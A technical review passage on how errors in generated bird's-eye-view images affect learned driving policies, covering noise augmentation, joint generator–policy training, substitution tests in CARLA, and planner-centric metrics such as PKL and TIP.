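Dos Santos and colleagues weighted the generator's training images by how rare the expert's steering and throttle were at that moment, so that curves and junctions counted for more. On a held-out route in Town01, the IoU for road, planned route and lane boundaries each rose by about 0.05. In Town02, the gains for road and route were only 0.02 to 0.03, and lane boundaries did not improve. The IoU for vehicles fell slightly in both towns, presumably because the car's own steering indicates little about where other vehicles are.

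### Artificial noise

A developer can give the policy some practice with errors by randomly altering perfect images. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) train with a BEV image covering 192 by 192 metres and randomly change the positions, headings and speeds of the other road users in it.

Their planner uses flow matching, a method that learns to turn random numbers into realistic outputs. An expert's plan z consists of 64 future accelerations and path curvatures, covering 3.2 seconds. Training mixes the plan with random numbers ε,

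xₜ = t z + (1 − t) ε,

where t runs from 0 (only random numbers) to 1 (only the expert's plan). The network receives xₜ, t and the BEV, and learns to predict z − ε, the direction from the random numbers to the plan. To drive, the planner starts from a plan of all zeros and follows the predicted directions in ten small steps. The car executes only the first action and then plans again, 20 times per second. The random numbers ε are part of this method and have nothing to do with the noise in the image.

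The planner learned from about 35 hours of simulated driving on city streets and roundabouts in Parma. In closed-loop tests, it collided in fewer than 4% of episodes, both on familiar kinds of road and on new ones that included motorways. It completed about 98% of routes. Ceresini and colleagues used clean images in these tests and did not train a version without the noise, so the results can't show whether the noise helped. They leave tests with imperfect images to future work.

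Their noise also covers only some of the errors a generator makes. It moves vehicles but never removes or adds any, and it leaves the road and route unchanged. Errors that change from one frame to the next, such as flickering lanes and vehicles, may be a particular problem for this planner and would probably make the ride rougher. Within a single plan, acceleration changed at 0.07 m/s³ on average, but the car's actual acceleration changed at 1.32 m/s³. Ceresini and colleagues attribute the gap to the planner's sensitivity to small differences between successive images.

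Three other studies do isolate the effect of noise. Stoll, Mazzola and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data*, trained policies at Bosch on BEV images from a simple simulator and flipped random pixels between 0 and 1. This had no measurable effect in clean simulation. They then ran the policies on recorded data from a real car, using images built from a map and a list of detected vehicles. The table shows how far, in metres, the end of the planned path moved from one plan to the next.

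| Pixels flipped in training | Stop-and-go traffic | On a priority lane | Giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 1.97 | 1.16 |
| 1% | 1.11 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

The noise made the plans steadier, which should give a smoother ride. Steadier plans aren't necessarily safer, since a policy that ignored other vehicles could also plan very steadily. The noise was also mild, in that flipping 1% of the pixels practically never hides a car. At the study's scale of 0.25 metres per pixel, a car covers about 130 pixels, of which roughly one changes. Stoll and colleagues also tried flipping connected groups of pixels and altering objects' outlines, but saw no further benefit.

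More specific changes to the training scenes had a larger effect. The policy failed on the road when the perception system detected vehicles in a nearby car park, which the simulator had never included. Stoll and colleagues added stationary vehicles beside the simulated roads and varied the size of all vehicles. In a simulated test at higher speed, the policy succeeded in 2% of runs with varied sizes alone, 71% with roadside vehicles alone and 100% with both. In most of the failures, the policy drove too slowly to reach the goal in time. After several rounds of such fixes, the real car completed about nine out of ten drives through roundabouts and along country roads without intervention.

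Chen, Platinsky and colleagues (2021), in *What data do we need for training an AV motion planner?*, used recordings from Lyft's self-driving cars to test whether errors in the training images harm a planner that gets good images while driving. In one experiment, they shifted other vehicles until each overlapped its true outline with an IoU of only 0.1, which for a 4.5-metre car means a shift of about 3.7 metres along its length. They also rotated vehicles, with a noise level of 30 degrees. The planner's open-loop error increased by about one centimetre.

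This seems surprisingly robust, but the planner only had to predict the next 1.2 seconds, and the expert's path rarely depends on another car's exact position in that time. Leaving vehicles out of the training images hurt performance more. Both the open-loop error and the closed-loop collision rate were clearly worse when the images showed only vehicles within 20 metres rather than 40.

On nuPlan, a planning benchmark with recordings from four cities, training with noise made driving worse. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) changed the positions, headings and sizes of detected road users by amounts based on the errors of a real perception system. The planner reads lists of lines and objects instead of a BEV image. In closed-loop tests, where 1 is the best score, the planner trained on clean data scored 0.67 with clean inputs and 0.64 with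 noisy ones. The planner trained with noise scored 0.60 and 0.59, so its score fell less when the inputs became noisy but was still lower than that of the planner trained on clean data.

A simple calculation shows how noise can weaken a policy. Suppose the expert brakes at 4 m/s² whenever a car is ahead, which happens in 10% of the examples, and that training noise adds an invented car to 10% of the others. Of all the images that show a car, the car is real in

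0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 53%.

A policy trained to minimise squared error then brakes at 0.53 × 4 = 2.1 m/s², about half as hard as it should for a real car. If the generator adds nonexistent cars that often, this braking gives the lowest expected squared error, but it is hardly safe. If the generator rarely adds them, the noise has weakened the braking without any benefit.

The strongest evidence that training noise should resemble the real errors comes from indoor robots. *VLD* (2025) trained a policy to reach a goal using its distance from the goal, then replaced that distance with a network's estimate from images. A version trained with noise that was independent of the scene succeeded in more than 94% of runs in each of two collections of indoor scenes when it had its training signal, but in only 5% and 12% with the network's estimates. Another version trained with noise that copied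 how the network's errors depend on the viewpoint. It did worse than the first with its training signal, but succeeded in 59% and 76% of runs with the network's estimates. It had also learned to look around regularly, which gave the network better views of the goal.

For driving, this suggests making a generator's lane errors larger at junctions, for example, and hiding distant pedestrians more often than near ones. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the errors of modern object detectors, because simpler noise models miss some of the ways detectors fail. The network's errors raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85%. The researchers used the network to test planners, but a developer could also use it to produce training noise.

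Whether training on noise helps also depends on the learning algorithm. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) trained simulated robots with areas of noisy lidar readings. With the algorithm PPO, policies trained on noise did better than the clean-trained policy once the noisy areas in the test were large enough. With another algorithm, TD3, training on noise generally didn't help, and the clean-trained policy was best in every test. The noise-trained PPO policies also took more risks, whereas the clean-trained one tended to let the time run out when its readings were unreliable. Waiting too long in a car would block traffic, but driving on through unreliable readings could hit someone.

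### A frozen generator

The most direct way to make the noise in the training images match the generator's errors is to train the policy on the generator's own output, as Müller and colleagues did with road masks.

In *Privileged to Predicted*, Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023) used reinforcement learning in CARLA to train policies on partly predicted BEV images. They started from Roach, a policy that reads an exact BEV image, and replaced parts of the image with the output of a generator trained on 20 hours of driving in six towns. When the generator predicted road, lane lines, vehicles and pedestrians together, its IoU was only 0.13 for lane lines and 0.01 for pedestrians. When it predicted only road and lane lines, its IoU was 0.92 for road and 0.76 for lane lines, so they kept the vehicles and pedestrians exact.

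In the first test, a Roach policy trained on perfect images received predicted road and lane lines instead. Its driving score fell from 77.8 to 72.9, a small difference given a standard deviation of about 19 points over three runs. But the policy kept driving even when these predictions were very poor, because it was mostly following the drawn route. A policy trained without road or lane channels scored 86.8. The small loss therefore doesn't show that Roach can tolerate errors in the channels it depends on.

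The planned route was much harder to replace. Özsüer and colleagues trained a network to draw it from the exact road and lane lines and the next five waypoints, then trained a new policy on the network's output. After twice as many training steps as Roach, this policy scored 48.4 and completed 57% of its routes, compared with 93% for Roach. This was a single training run, but the size of the drop suggests that training on a generator's output can't make up for poor information about where to go.

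The traffic-light input was easier to replace. A small classifier predicted from the front-camera image whether a red light applied to the car, rather than drawing where the car had to stop. The policy scored no more than 5 when it received this prediction as a separate number alongside the image. When the answer filled a whole channel with ones or zeros, the policy scored 74.7 with exact answers and 65.9 with the classifier's. The format of an input can therefore matter more than its errors. Özsüer and colleagues suspect that the policy ignored the separate number because it relied mainly on the image.

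A frozen generator causes a further problem in reinforcement learning. An untrained policy drives badly and soon leaves the car facing a wall or sideways across the road. The generator had learned from competent driving, and its predictions were far worse in these positions than on the validation data. Common image augmentations did not solve this. The generator also has to run at every step of a long training process, so Özsüer and colleagues ruled out large generators such as BEVFormer.

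Behaviour cloning avoids both problems during training, because a developer can generate all the images for the recorded drives in advance. But if the generator was trained on the same drives, its images of them will be more accurate than its images of new streets, and on the road the policy will again face errors that were not in its training data. A simple remedy is to split the recordings in two, train a generator on each half, and use each generator to produce the policy's training images for the other half.

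The policy may not need predicted images from the start of training. Chen, Platinsky and colleagues trained planners on 100 hours of recordings with reduced sensor range and field of view, then briefly, at a tenth of the normal learning rate, on 10 hours of full-quality data. For several combinations of range and field of view, these planners came close to one trained on 100 hours of full-quality data. The planners moved from poor images to good ones, whereas a policy first trained on perfect images would move the other way. Still, a short second stage on the generator's output is easy to try and leaves less to redo when the generator changes.

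### Training the generator and the policy together

In *Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Mid-level Input Generation for Autonomous Driving*, Couto and Antonelo (2023) train the two parts of their system, hGAIL, at the same time. Each part pairs a network that produces an output with a discriminator, a network that judges that output.

The first part is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which draws the BEV. Its generator G receives three front-camera images, a sparse list of route points about 50 metres apart, and a command such as "left". It draws the planned route, the drivable area and the lane boundaries. The image discriminator D sees the same inputs together with either the true BEV or the generated one, and has to tell which it is. With x for the inputs, y for the true BEV and z for random noise, D tries to increase

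E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))],

and G tries to decrease it. G also pays a penalty for every difference between its pixels and the true ones, which keeps it from drawing a realistic picture of some other street.

The second part is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains the policy. A driving discriminator, also written D, looks at a situation s and an action a, and gives a high score if the pair looks like the expert's driving. It tries to increase

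E_expert[D(s, a)] − E_policy[D(s, a)],

while the policy tries to decrease the same quantity by driving in a way that earns high scores. Two further terms, left out here, encourage varied actions and keep D from changing too abruptly. The score serves as the reward for PPO, so nobody has to write a reward by hand.

Couto and Antonelo also add a behaviour cloning loss with a small weight, 0.004, to guide the policy while the discriminator is still learning. Another term pushes the last few actions of an episode towards slowing down if it ended in a collision, and towards accelerating if it ended because the car stood still for too long.

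Training runs as follows:

1. The BEV generator first trains on the expert's 21,287 recorded pairs, going through them four times.
2. The policy drives in six copies of Town01 at once, using predicted BEV images. The simulator stores the true BEV at every step. Any infraction ends the episode, and the car restarts at a random place.
3. After 12,288 steps in total, the driving discriminator trains on the new driving and the expert's. It judges the actions alongside the true BEV, so image errors do not distort its scores.
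4. The policy trains on the new driving with PPO.
5. The BEV generator and the image discriminator train on the new camera images and the matching true BEVs.
6. The process repeats from step 2, about 90 times or more.

The BEV generator and the policy share training data but have separate losses. Driving mistakes never adjust the generator directly, so training doesn't push it to encode information for the policy in a form people can't read, and its images stay readable. Step 5 works like DAgger applied to perception, in that the policy drives and the simulator provides the correct image for wherever the car ends up. This addresses the problem Özsüer and colleagues had with strange positions. It also makes the method depend on simulation, because nobody has the true BEV for every frame on a real road.

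Couto and Antonelo tested the trained system in Town02, a town they had not used to train either part. A car can make six different turns or crossings at each of the town's eight T-junctions, which gives 48 tests of about 100 metres each. There was no other traffic.

| System | Turns completed, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| hGAIL | 47 |
| hGAIL without the route points drawn as an image | 42 |
| Behaviour cloning with a GAN-generated BEV | 24 |
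| GAIL from camera images | 4 |

GAIL with the true BEV also learned to complete whole routes in Town02, while behaviour cloning and the camera-only agent completed none. The 48 tests are not independent. Behaviour cloning failed all eight attempts at each of two kinds of turn and passed 24 of the 32 attempts at the other four, so its failures probably reflect a few gaps in what it learned. The difference between 47 and 24 passes is still large.

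It is less clear that training the generator and policy together caused this result. The behaviour cloning policy and its GAN learned only from the ten recorded drives, which lasted about 36 minutes. By cycle 90, hGAIL had taken 1.1 million steps in Town01, or about 31 hours at ten steps per second, with a true BEV at every step. Its generator therefore had far more data, and its policy far more practice. To isolate the effect of joint training, Couto and Antonelo would have needed to train a GAIL policy on a frozen generator that had seen equally varied situations. Thirty-six minutes of recordings may still be enough for behaviour cloning, since Antonelo and colleagues later scored 98 in Town02 with a similar amount, though they used density weights and perfect images.

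The camera-only agent also trained in the simulator, but its disadvantage was that it never received the BEV labels that taught hGAIL what a road looks like from above. It had to learn vision from the discriminator's scores and a weak behaviour cloning loss. It managed only 4 turns out of 48, which shows that this signal was too poor. The result supports using the labels in some way, but it doesn't show that the policy needs a BEV image as input. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that acts on the camera images and learns to predict the BEV as a side task.

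### When predicted images beat perfect ones

Couto and Antonelo then added traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles, and trained two new agents for each method. They weighted the behaviour cloning loss by inverse action density so the agents would learn to obey the lights. The table gives the results in Town01 and then in Town02.

| Driver | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Vehicle collisions per km | Red lights run per km |
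|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert program | 86 → 46 | 98 → 82 | 0 → 0.31 | 0.62 → 2.03 |
| hGAIL | 82 → 45 | 95 → 66 | 0.14 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 2.24 |
| GAIL with the true BEV | 67 → 22 | 97 → 72 | 0.76 → 3.93 | 0.53 → 2.24 |
| GAIL from camera images | 28 → 5 | 50 → 10 | 0.36 → 10.76 | 2.63 → 0.62 |

In Town02, hGAIL scored twice as high with predicted images as the other GAIL agents did with perfect ones. Couto and Antonelo suggest that noise in the predicted images may have made the policy more robust. If so, perfect images would be a poor choice for training even when a developer has them.

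The sample is too small to establish this. With two agents per method, even if both hGAIL agents beat both of the others, that would happen by chance one time in six. The expert's score in Town02 is another reason for caution. The expert that the agents learned from scored only 46 there and ran two red lights per kilometre, so hGAIL's 45 means that it matched a poor driver.

The kind of mistake also fits the explanation badly. In Town02, the agents ran equally many red lights under both methods. Those with the true BEV completed slightly more of their routes but scored lower because they hit vehicles about four times as often. Neither BEV has a vehicle channel. All the agents received information about traffic through three extra yes-or-no inputs, which indicated whether a traffic light, a pedestrian or a vehicle had been detected in front of the cameras. The noise was therefore in an image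 of the road that did not show the vehicles the agents were hitting.

The agents with the true BEV did not need to be robust to perception errors, since their images were also perfect in the tests. The noise could only have helped indirectly, for example by making the policy rely less on the image and more on the three detection inputs. The results of Stoll and colleagues and Karnchanachari and colleagues give this idea little support. In their tests with clean inputs, training with noise made no measurable difference or made driving worse.

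Another possible explanation is that hGAIL did better because the predicted BEV contained traces of the traffic that the true BEV lacks. The generator works from camera images, so a van that hides part of the road may leave a blurred edge or a gap in the predicted BEV. Couto and Antonelo show an example in which the generator draws the road as if the vehicles in front were not there, but slight distortions could still indicate to the policy roughly where a vehicle is.

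Two experiments could help separate these explanations. One would train agents on the true BEV with artificial noise unrelated to the traffic. If they hit fewer vehicles, the noise itself is useful. The other would give every agent a vehicle channel, which would make any traces in the predicted image largely redundant. Both would need many more than two agents per method.

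## Measuring what perception errors do to the driving

The agents in the hGAIL comparison differed in both their training and the images they drove with, so their results can't show how much harm the image errors did. The substitution test changes only the images.

### The substitution test

The test has four steps:

1. Train a policy on ground-truth BEV images, then freeze it.
2. Let the policy drive a set of routes in closed loop with ground-truth images.
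3. Repeat the same routes from the same starting points, with a BEV generator supplying the images.
4. Compare the two sets of drives.

The policy and the roads stay the same, so any difference larger than the normal variation between runs must come from the generator. A developer can also find out which channel causes the failures by replacing one exact channel at a time with a predicted one. For example, the route can be predicted while the road and lanes stay exact.

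A small difference doesn't prove the generator is accurate, because the policy may hardly use the predicted channels, as with Roach's road and lane lines. The result also applies only to the pair of policy and generator tested. Like hGAIL's training, the test needs a simulator to supply the true BEV.

### One completed drive out of ten

Dos Santos and colleagues ran the test in CARLA with one policy and five generators. The policy learned by behaviour cloning from ground-truth images only. It took as input the road, planned-route and lane-boundary channels, the car's speed and its own previous commands. The researchers removed all other traffic and switched off the traffic lights, so only errors in the fixed parts of the scene could affect the driving. They ran five episodes per town with each generator, and an episode ended when the car reached its destination or committed an infraction.

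Two of the generators, a U-Net and a Cross-View Transformer (CVT), came from the group's 2025 study and produce three channels. The other three are CVTs that produce six channels. One of these trained on the small 2025 dataset of clean expert driving. Another trained on about ten times as many images, recorded while random disturbances to the steering and throttle pushed the car off course, sometimes into the opposite lane or off the road. The third trained on the same large dataset, but with density weighting, which gives rare manoeuvres more influence. The table gives the distances driven and the mean IoU of the three channels on the Town02 test images.

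| Source of the BEV | Town01 (m) | Town02 (m) | Episodes completed, out of 10 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 598 | 604 | 10 | – |
| U-Net, three channels | 115 | 22 | 0 | 0.56 |
| CVT, three channels | 159 | 27 | 0 | 0.67 |
| CVT, six channels, small dataset | 120 | 28 | 0 | 0.45 |
| CVT, six channels, large dataset | 151 | 52 | 0 | 0.55 |
| CVT, six channels, large dataset, weighted | 261 | 106 | 1 | 0.57 |

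With perfect images, the policy completed all ten episodes without an infraction. With the best generator, it completed only one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.0001). In Town01 it covered 44% of the distance it had covered with perfect images, and in Town02 18%. It completed no episodes with the generator that had the highest mean IoU.

Most failures happened at curves and junctions. At one left turn in Town02, the better generators tended to draw the route straight ahead, and every car that reached it failed. At another, the route IoU was 0.16 for the weighted generator and 0.09 for the unweighted one, and neither car made the turn. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that the route channel is the main bottleneck. This is plausible, since the route is the policy's only indication of where to turn. But their evidence is a few images from the moments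 around a failure, and they never tested the conclusion by replacing the channels one at a time.

A real car would get its route from its navigation system, so it would not have to find the route with cameras. The generators also received the route as a sparse map and had to turn that map into a band along the road. Drawing the band from a detailed map and the car's estimated position might avoid many of these failures, though errors in that position would shift the band.

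The ranking of the generators is much less certain than the gap between them and ground truth. One completed episode out of ten is not statistically different from none. If the completed route was of average length, the weighted generator's other four episodes in Town01 covered an average of about 30% of the ground-truth distance, compared with 27% for all five episodes with the three-channel CVT. The policy also samples its actions at random, so another run from the same starting point could end differently.

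The three-channel CVT was also trained on less data than the weighted one and had fewer channels to generate. Only a comparison of the two generators trained on the large dataset isolates the effect of the weighting. The car drove further with the weighted one in both towns, but each generator was trained only once.

Some of the paper's text does not match its tables. The text puts each route at about 1,241 metres, whereas the table lists about 600 for the policy that finished every route. The text also gives the three-channel CVT the shortest average distance, but it came second among the five generators in Town01, and in Town02 the car drove a shorter distance with the U-Net. The paper attributes better route images at critical places to the weighting, but at the Town01 curve it examines, the route IoU was 0.59 with weighting and 0.67 without it. Both cars got round the curve, which the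 paper credits mostly to the larger dataset.

The policy had never trained on predicted images, so the results show what happens when a developer attaches a generator to a finished policy. Some training on images with the generator's errors might have helped, but it could hardly have taught the policy to turn left when the image shows the route going straight on.

### Why average overlap misleads

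Suppose a generator draws everything one pixel too far to the right. For a straight road 40 pixels wide, the drawn and true areas share 39 columns out of 41, so the IoU is 0.95. For a pedestrian of 2 by 2 pixels, they share two pixels out of six, so the IoU is 0.33. For a lane line one pixel wide, they don't overlap, so the IoU is zero. At 0.2 metres per pixel, the error is 20 centimetres in all three cases and would rarely affect the driving.

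A serious error can reduce overlap very little. If the same road runs the full height of a 192-pixel image, it covers 7,680 pixels. Erasing a strip five pixels deep across it removes 200 of them and leaves an IoU of 0.97, but the road in the policy's input now has a one-metre gap.

Averaging over a drive hides errors at junctions in the same way. If a fraction f of the frames show junctions, the average is

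(1 − f) × IoU on straight road + f × IoU at junctions.

With f = 0.1, a generator that scores 0.80 on straight road and 0.10 at junctions averages 0.73. Another that scores 0.70 and 0.60 averages 0.69 but is far more likely to get the car through a junction. Averaging over channels also distorts the comparison. On the Town01 evaluation routes, the three-channel CVT had a mean IoU of 0.76 and the weighted generator 0.71, but nearly all of the CVT's lead came from lane boundaries.

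A generator's measured accuracy also depends on the test drives. The six-channel CVT trained on the small dataset had a mean IoU of 0.25 on the Town01 validation route but 0.45 in Town02, a town not in its training data, probably because the validation drives included the disturbed driving and the Town02 drives did not. Testing on images from an expert's clean driving can therefore greatly overstate how accurate a generator will be once a policy has drifted off course.

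### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Instead of counting wrong pixels or boxes, a developer can measure how much the errors change what a planner would do. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, propose such a score for object detectors, the planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a network to predict a car's path from BEV images of the map and the surrounding objects. For each of several moments in the next few seconds, it gives the probability that the car will be in each cell of a grid. The network predicts once from the true objects, giving p, and once from the detected objects, giving q. The score is

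PKL = Σ p(x, t) log [p(x, t)/q(x, t)],

where the sum runs over all cells x and future times t. It is zero if the errors leave the prediction unchanged.

Suppose the network gives a 90% probability that the car will have driven on by a certain moment and a 10% probability that it will have stopped. If falsely detecting another car in the lane reverses these probabilities, that moment adds 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln (1/9) = 1.76 to the score. If missing a car parked behind it changes them only to 89% and 11%, that moment adds 0.0005.

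In tests on nuScenes, PKL penalised missed vehicles more when they were close or fast, while the standard nuScenes detection score (NDS) barely changed. Philion and colleagues also asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes where PKL and NDS ranked the errors differently. The workers' answers matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses, though some of their comments suggest they hadn't fully understood the task.

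PKL assumes that other road users do not react to the car. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) also points out that the network PKL depends on isn't given the intended route, so it may be unable to tell whether the car should turn left or right at a junction. This would be a serious gap for a policy like the one in the CARLA test, whose failures came from the route channel.

A large change of plan can also be harmless, and a small one can be disastrous. Driving in a wide arc around an invented traffic cone wastes a little time, whereas moving slightly to one side may be enough to hit a real one. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, therefore measure how the errors change the planner's preferences. Their planner gives each action a in a scene s a utility U(s, a) and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Let a\* be the best action given the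 true scene. The planner's preference for a\* over another action a is

ξ(a) = E[U(s, a\*)] − E[U(s, a)].

Their score, TIP, compares this preference under the perceived scene with the preference under the true one and takes the worst case:

TIP = min over a of [ξ_perceived(a) − ξ_true(a)].

The best possible score is zero, and a more negative score means a more harmful error.

In Li and Yang's example, a car two metres wide drives along the middle of a road six metres wide. A cone stands between 2 and 3 metres to the left of the centre, but perception places it between 0 and 1 metre to the left. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard has −5 and driving past has 0. The true preference for driving on is 0 − (−5) = 5. The perceived preference is −10 − (−5) = −5, so TIP is −10 and the car brakes unnecessarily. If perception had instead placed the cone between 2 and 3 metres to the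 right, the position error would be much larger, but the preference would still be 5 and TIP would be zero.

TIP can also account for how well a car brakes. In another example, a car travelling at 14 m/s needs about 30 metres to stop. Missing a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead makes little difference, because the car would hit it anyway. Missing one at 30 metres causes a collision that the car could just have avoided, so TIP rates this miss as the worst, while PKL rates the miss at 20 metres as worse.

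Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenarios on which TIP disagreed with another score. Their judgments matched TIP rather than NDS in 82% of comparisons, and TIP rather than PKL in 61%. Li and Yang tracked one of their own detectors through 15 passes over its training data. NDS tended to keep rising, but neither PKL nor TIP improved significantly after the seventh pass. Li and Yang warn that planner-based scores are comparable only when computed with the same planner.

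Human judgments of danger don't show how a car would drive. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) compared detection scores with closed-loop driving results. The researchers connected 16 lidar detectors in turn to PlanT, the planner that reads lists of objects, and drove 36 CARLA routes with each. PlanT received exact lane and traffic-light information throughout. The table gives the strength of the correlation between each detection score and the driving results, where 1 is a perfect linear relation.

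| Detection score | With driving score | With number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's last point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Ordinary detection scores therefore predicted driving quite well, at least as well as the change in the plan did. The ranking of the scores is uncertain, because with only 16 detectors the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95. Schreier and colleagues also measured the change in the plan only by how far the path moved, not by PKL or TIP. Weighting nearby objects more heavily raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score.

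These results are compatible with the CARLA substitution test. Other road users are present along most of a busy route, so a detector's mean accuracy covers many of the moments that matter. The drawn route matters most at a few junctions, which contribute little to the mean. Mean accuracy is reasonable for a first selection of detectors, and takes about four minutes to compute, while simulated driving takes three days for each detector.

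### Which errors do the most harm

Many perception errors hardly matter. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimate how hard a car would have to brake because of each error. If the car approaches an object at distance R with a closing speed of v and a reaction time of t, and the object keeps a constant speed, the necessary braking is

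v² / [2(R − vt)].

For an object that isn't really there, the method multiplies the average braking by the time the object persists, which gives the speed lost unnecessarily. For a missed object, it takes the highest braking required at any moment. On two datasets of real driving, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The thresholds are a matter of choice, and the method ignores lanes and road edges.

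**Missed objects** are most dangerous when they are in the car's path and stay missing for long enough. In the motorway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the car ahead reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late. At 30 m/s, a car travels 18 metres in that time. There were fewer collisions in stop-and-go traffic, but the car came within a metre of another vehicle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal perception.

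Flicker, in which a detector repeatedly loses and finds a visible car, can be mild or severe at the same average miss rate. Suppose the detector loses the car with probability a in each frame and, once it has lost it, finds it again with probability b in each frame. It then misses the car in a/(a + b) of frames, and an average gap lasts 1/b frames. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, it misses the car in 10% of frames, and at ten frames per second an average gap lasts about 0.1 seconds. With a = 0.0056 and b = 0.05, the miss rate is still about 10%, but an average gap lasts two seconds, during which a car at 14 m/s travels 28 metres. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of this kind to test driving software, because accuracy scores averaged over frames do not distinguish the two cases.

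Tracking software can fill short gaps in detection and remove brief false detections, but it adds a delay. Schreier and colleagues passed an object to the planner only after four consecutive frames. A policy that takes each predicted BEV image directly as input has no such filter unless the generator or the policy combines several frames.

Invented objects mainly cause needless braking. In one of Kaul and colleagues' examples, an invented object stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The necessary braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but it added up to 7.2 m/s, almost the car's entire speed of 8 m/s. Such braking can also be dangerous when traffic is close behind.

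For some planners, invented objects change decisions more often than missed ones. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compares a low-compute and a high-compute detector setting by their effect on PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. Switching between the settings changed the planner's safety loss in 45 situations, but in only 6 once the researchers removed the invented objects. This result understates the importance of missed objects, because an object that both settings miss cannot cause a difference between them. Even the high-compute setting found only 7.7 of the 18.5 objects in an average image. The test was also open-loop, so a missed object could not affect what happened later in the drive.

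Misplaced objects matter most near a boundary. According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), an error of about one metre is enough to put a vehicle in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. At 0.2 metres per pixel, that is about five pixels. Errors in an object's heading can matter even when its position is right, because heading indicates where the object will go next. PKL penalises heading errors more strongly than NDS does, although Philion and colleagues didn't design it to.

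None of these studies compares all the error types in closed loop with a policy that reads BEV images. The evidence that long misses are dangerous is the most direct, because these errors led to collisions in simulation. Dos Santos and colleagues' results suggest that a wrongly drawn route is the greater problem on empty roads.

### Stress tests with realistic errors

Running a full generator in a simulator is slow, and its worst errors may be too rare to appear in a short test. A perception error model is a faster substitute. It takes the true scene W and returns W + E, a scene with errors like those of a particular perception system, and the policy responds to W + E.

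Simple models of perception errors shift each object at random or delete it with a fixed probability. Hanselmann and colleagues designed EMPERROR to imitate errors that depend on the whole scene, such as duplicate cars along a camera's line of sight or similar heading errors in a row of parked cars. Its transformer network takes the true objects, a map and random numbers that select an error pattern, and outputs the boxes a detector might have produced. It also has extra outputs for objects that don't exist, and removing these outputs made it imitate the detector much less accurately.

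EMPERROR tests a planner trained by behaviour cloning on nuScenes recordings. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planned path hit something within three seconds. The last column shows the result of searching among plausible errors for the most harmful ones.

| Imitated detector | Real detections | Typical EMPERROR errors | Most harmful plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 5.88 |
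| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 6.28 |

The planner did about as well with typical imitated errors as with real detections, which suggests that the imitation is good enough for this purpose. The 85% increase mentioned earlier is the rise from 3.36 to 6.20. In the comparison with DETR3D, the harmful errors were no larger than the detector's usual ones and mostly led to sudden braking or acceleration. The researchers had trained a separate version of the planner on each detector's output, so training on a detector's errors did not make the planner safe against the worst of them.

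The test was open-loop, and the planner always had an exact map. EMPERROR models only errors in object boxes, so it could not reproduce the wrongly drawn routes that ended so many drives in CARLA. Testing for those would require a model trained on a BEV generator's errors.

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) found that a planner can cause a collision even when detection scores are near perfect. They studied two planners in five simulated traffic situations and found harmful errors in all five. With most of these errors, the detections still scored better than 99% of a modern detector's results on real data. In one left turn, the planner caused a collision after one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging six centimetres.

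These failures were isolated, in that small random changes to the errors usually prevented the collision. Nobody knows how likely such failures are overall. Sadeghi and colleagues had first adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical errors caused no collisions in any of the five situations. But 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of about 3%, which would be far too high for a car.

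### When open-loop scores hide a blind policy

Running the substitution test on recorded drives, by comparing the planned paths with and without perception errors, may save time, but the result can be badly misleading if the policy also receives the car's own speed. Li, Yu and colleagues showed this in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, using nuScenes and VAD, a planner that uses camera images and learned features instead of a BEV image. They replaced all its camera images with blank ones, and in another test gave it the wrong speed. They also trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives the car's speed, acceleration, turning angle and a driving command but no images. The table gives averages over plans of one, two and three seconds.

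| Planner and input | Distance from recorded path (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge strikes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| VAD, half the true speed | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Ego-MLP, no images | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |

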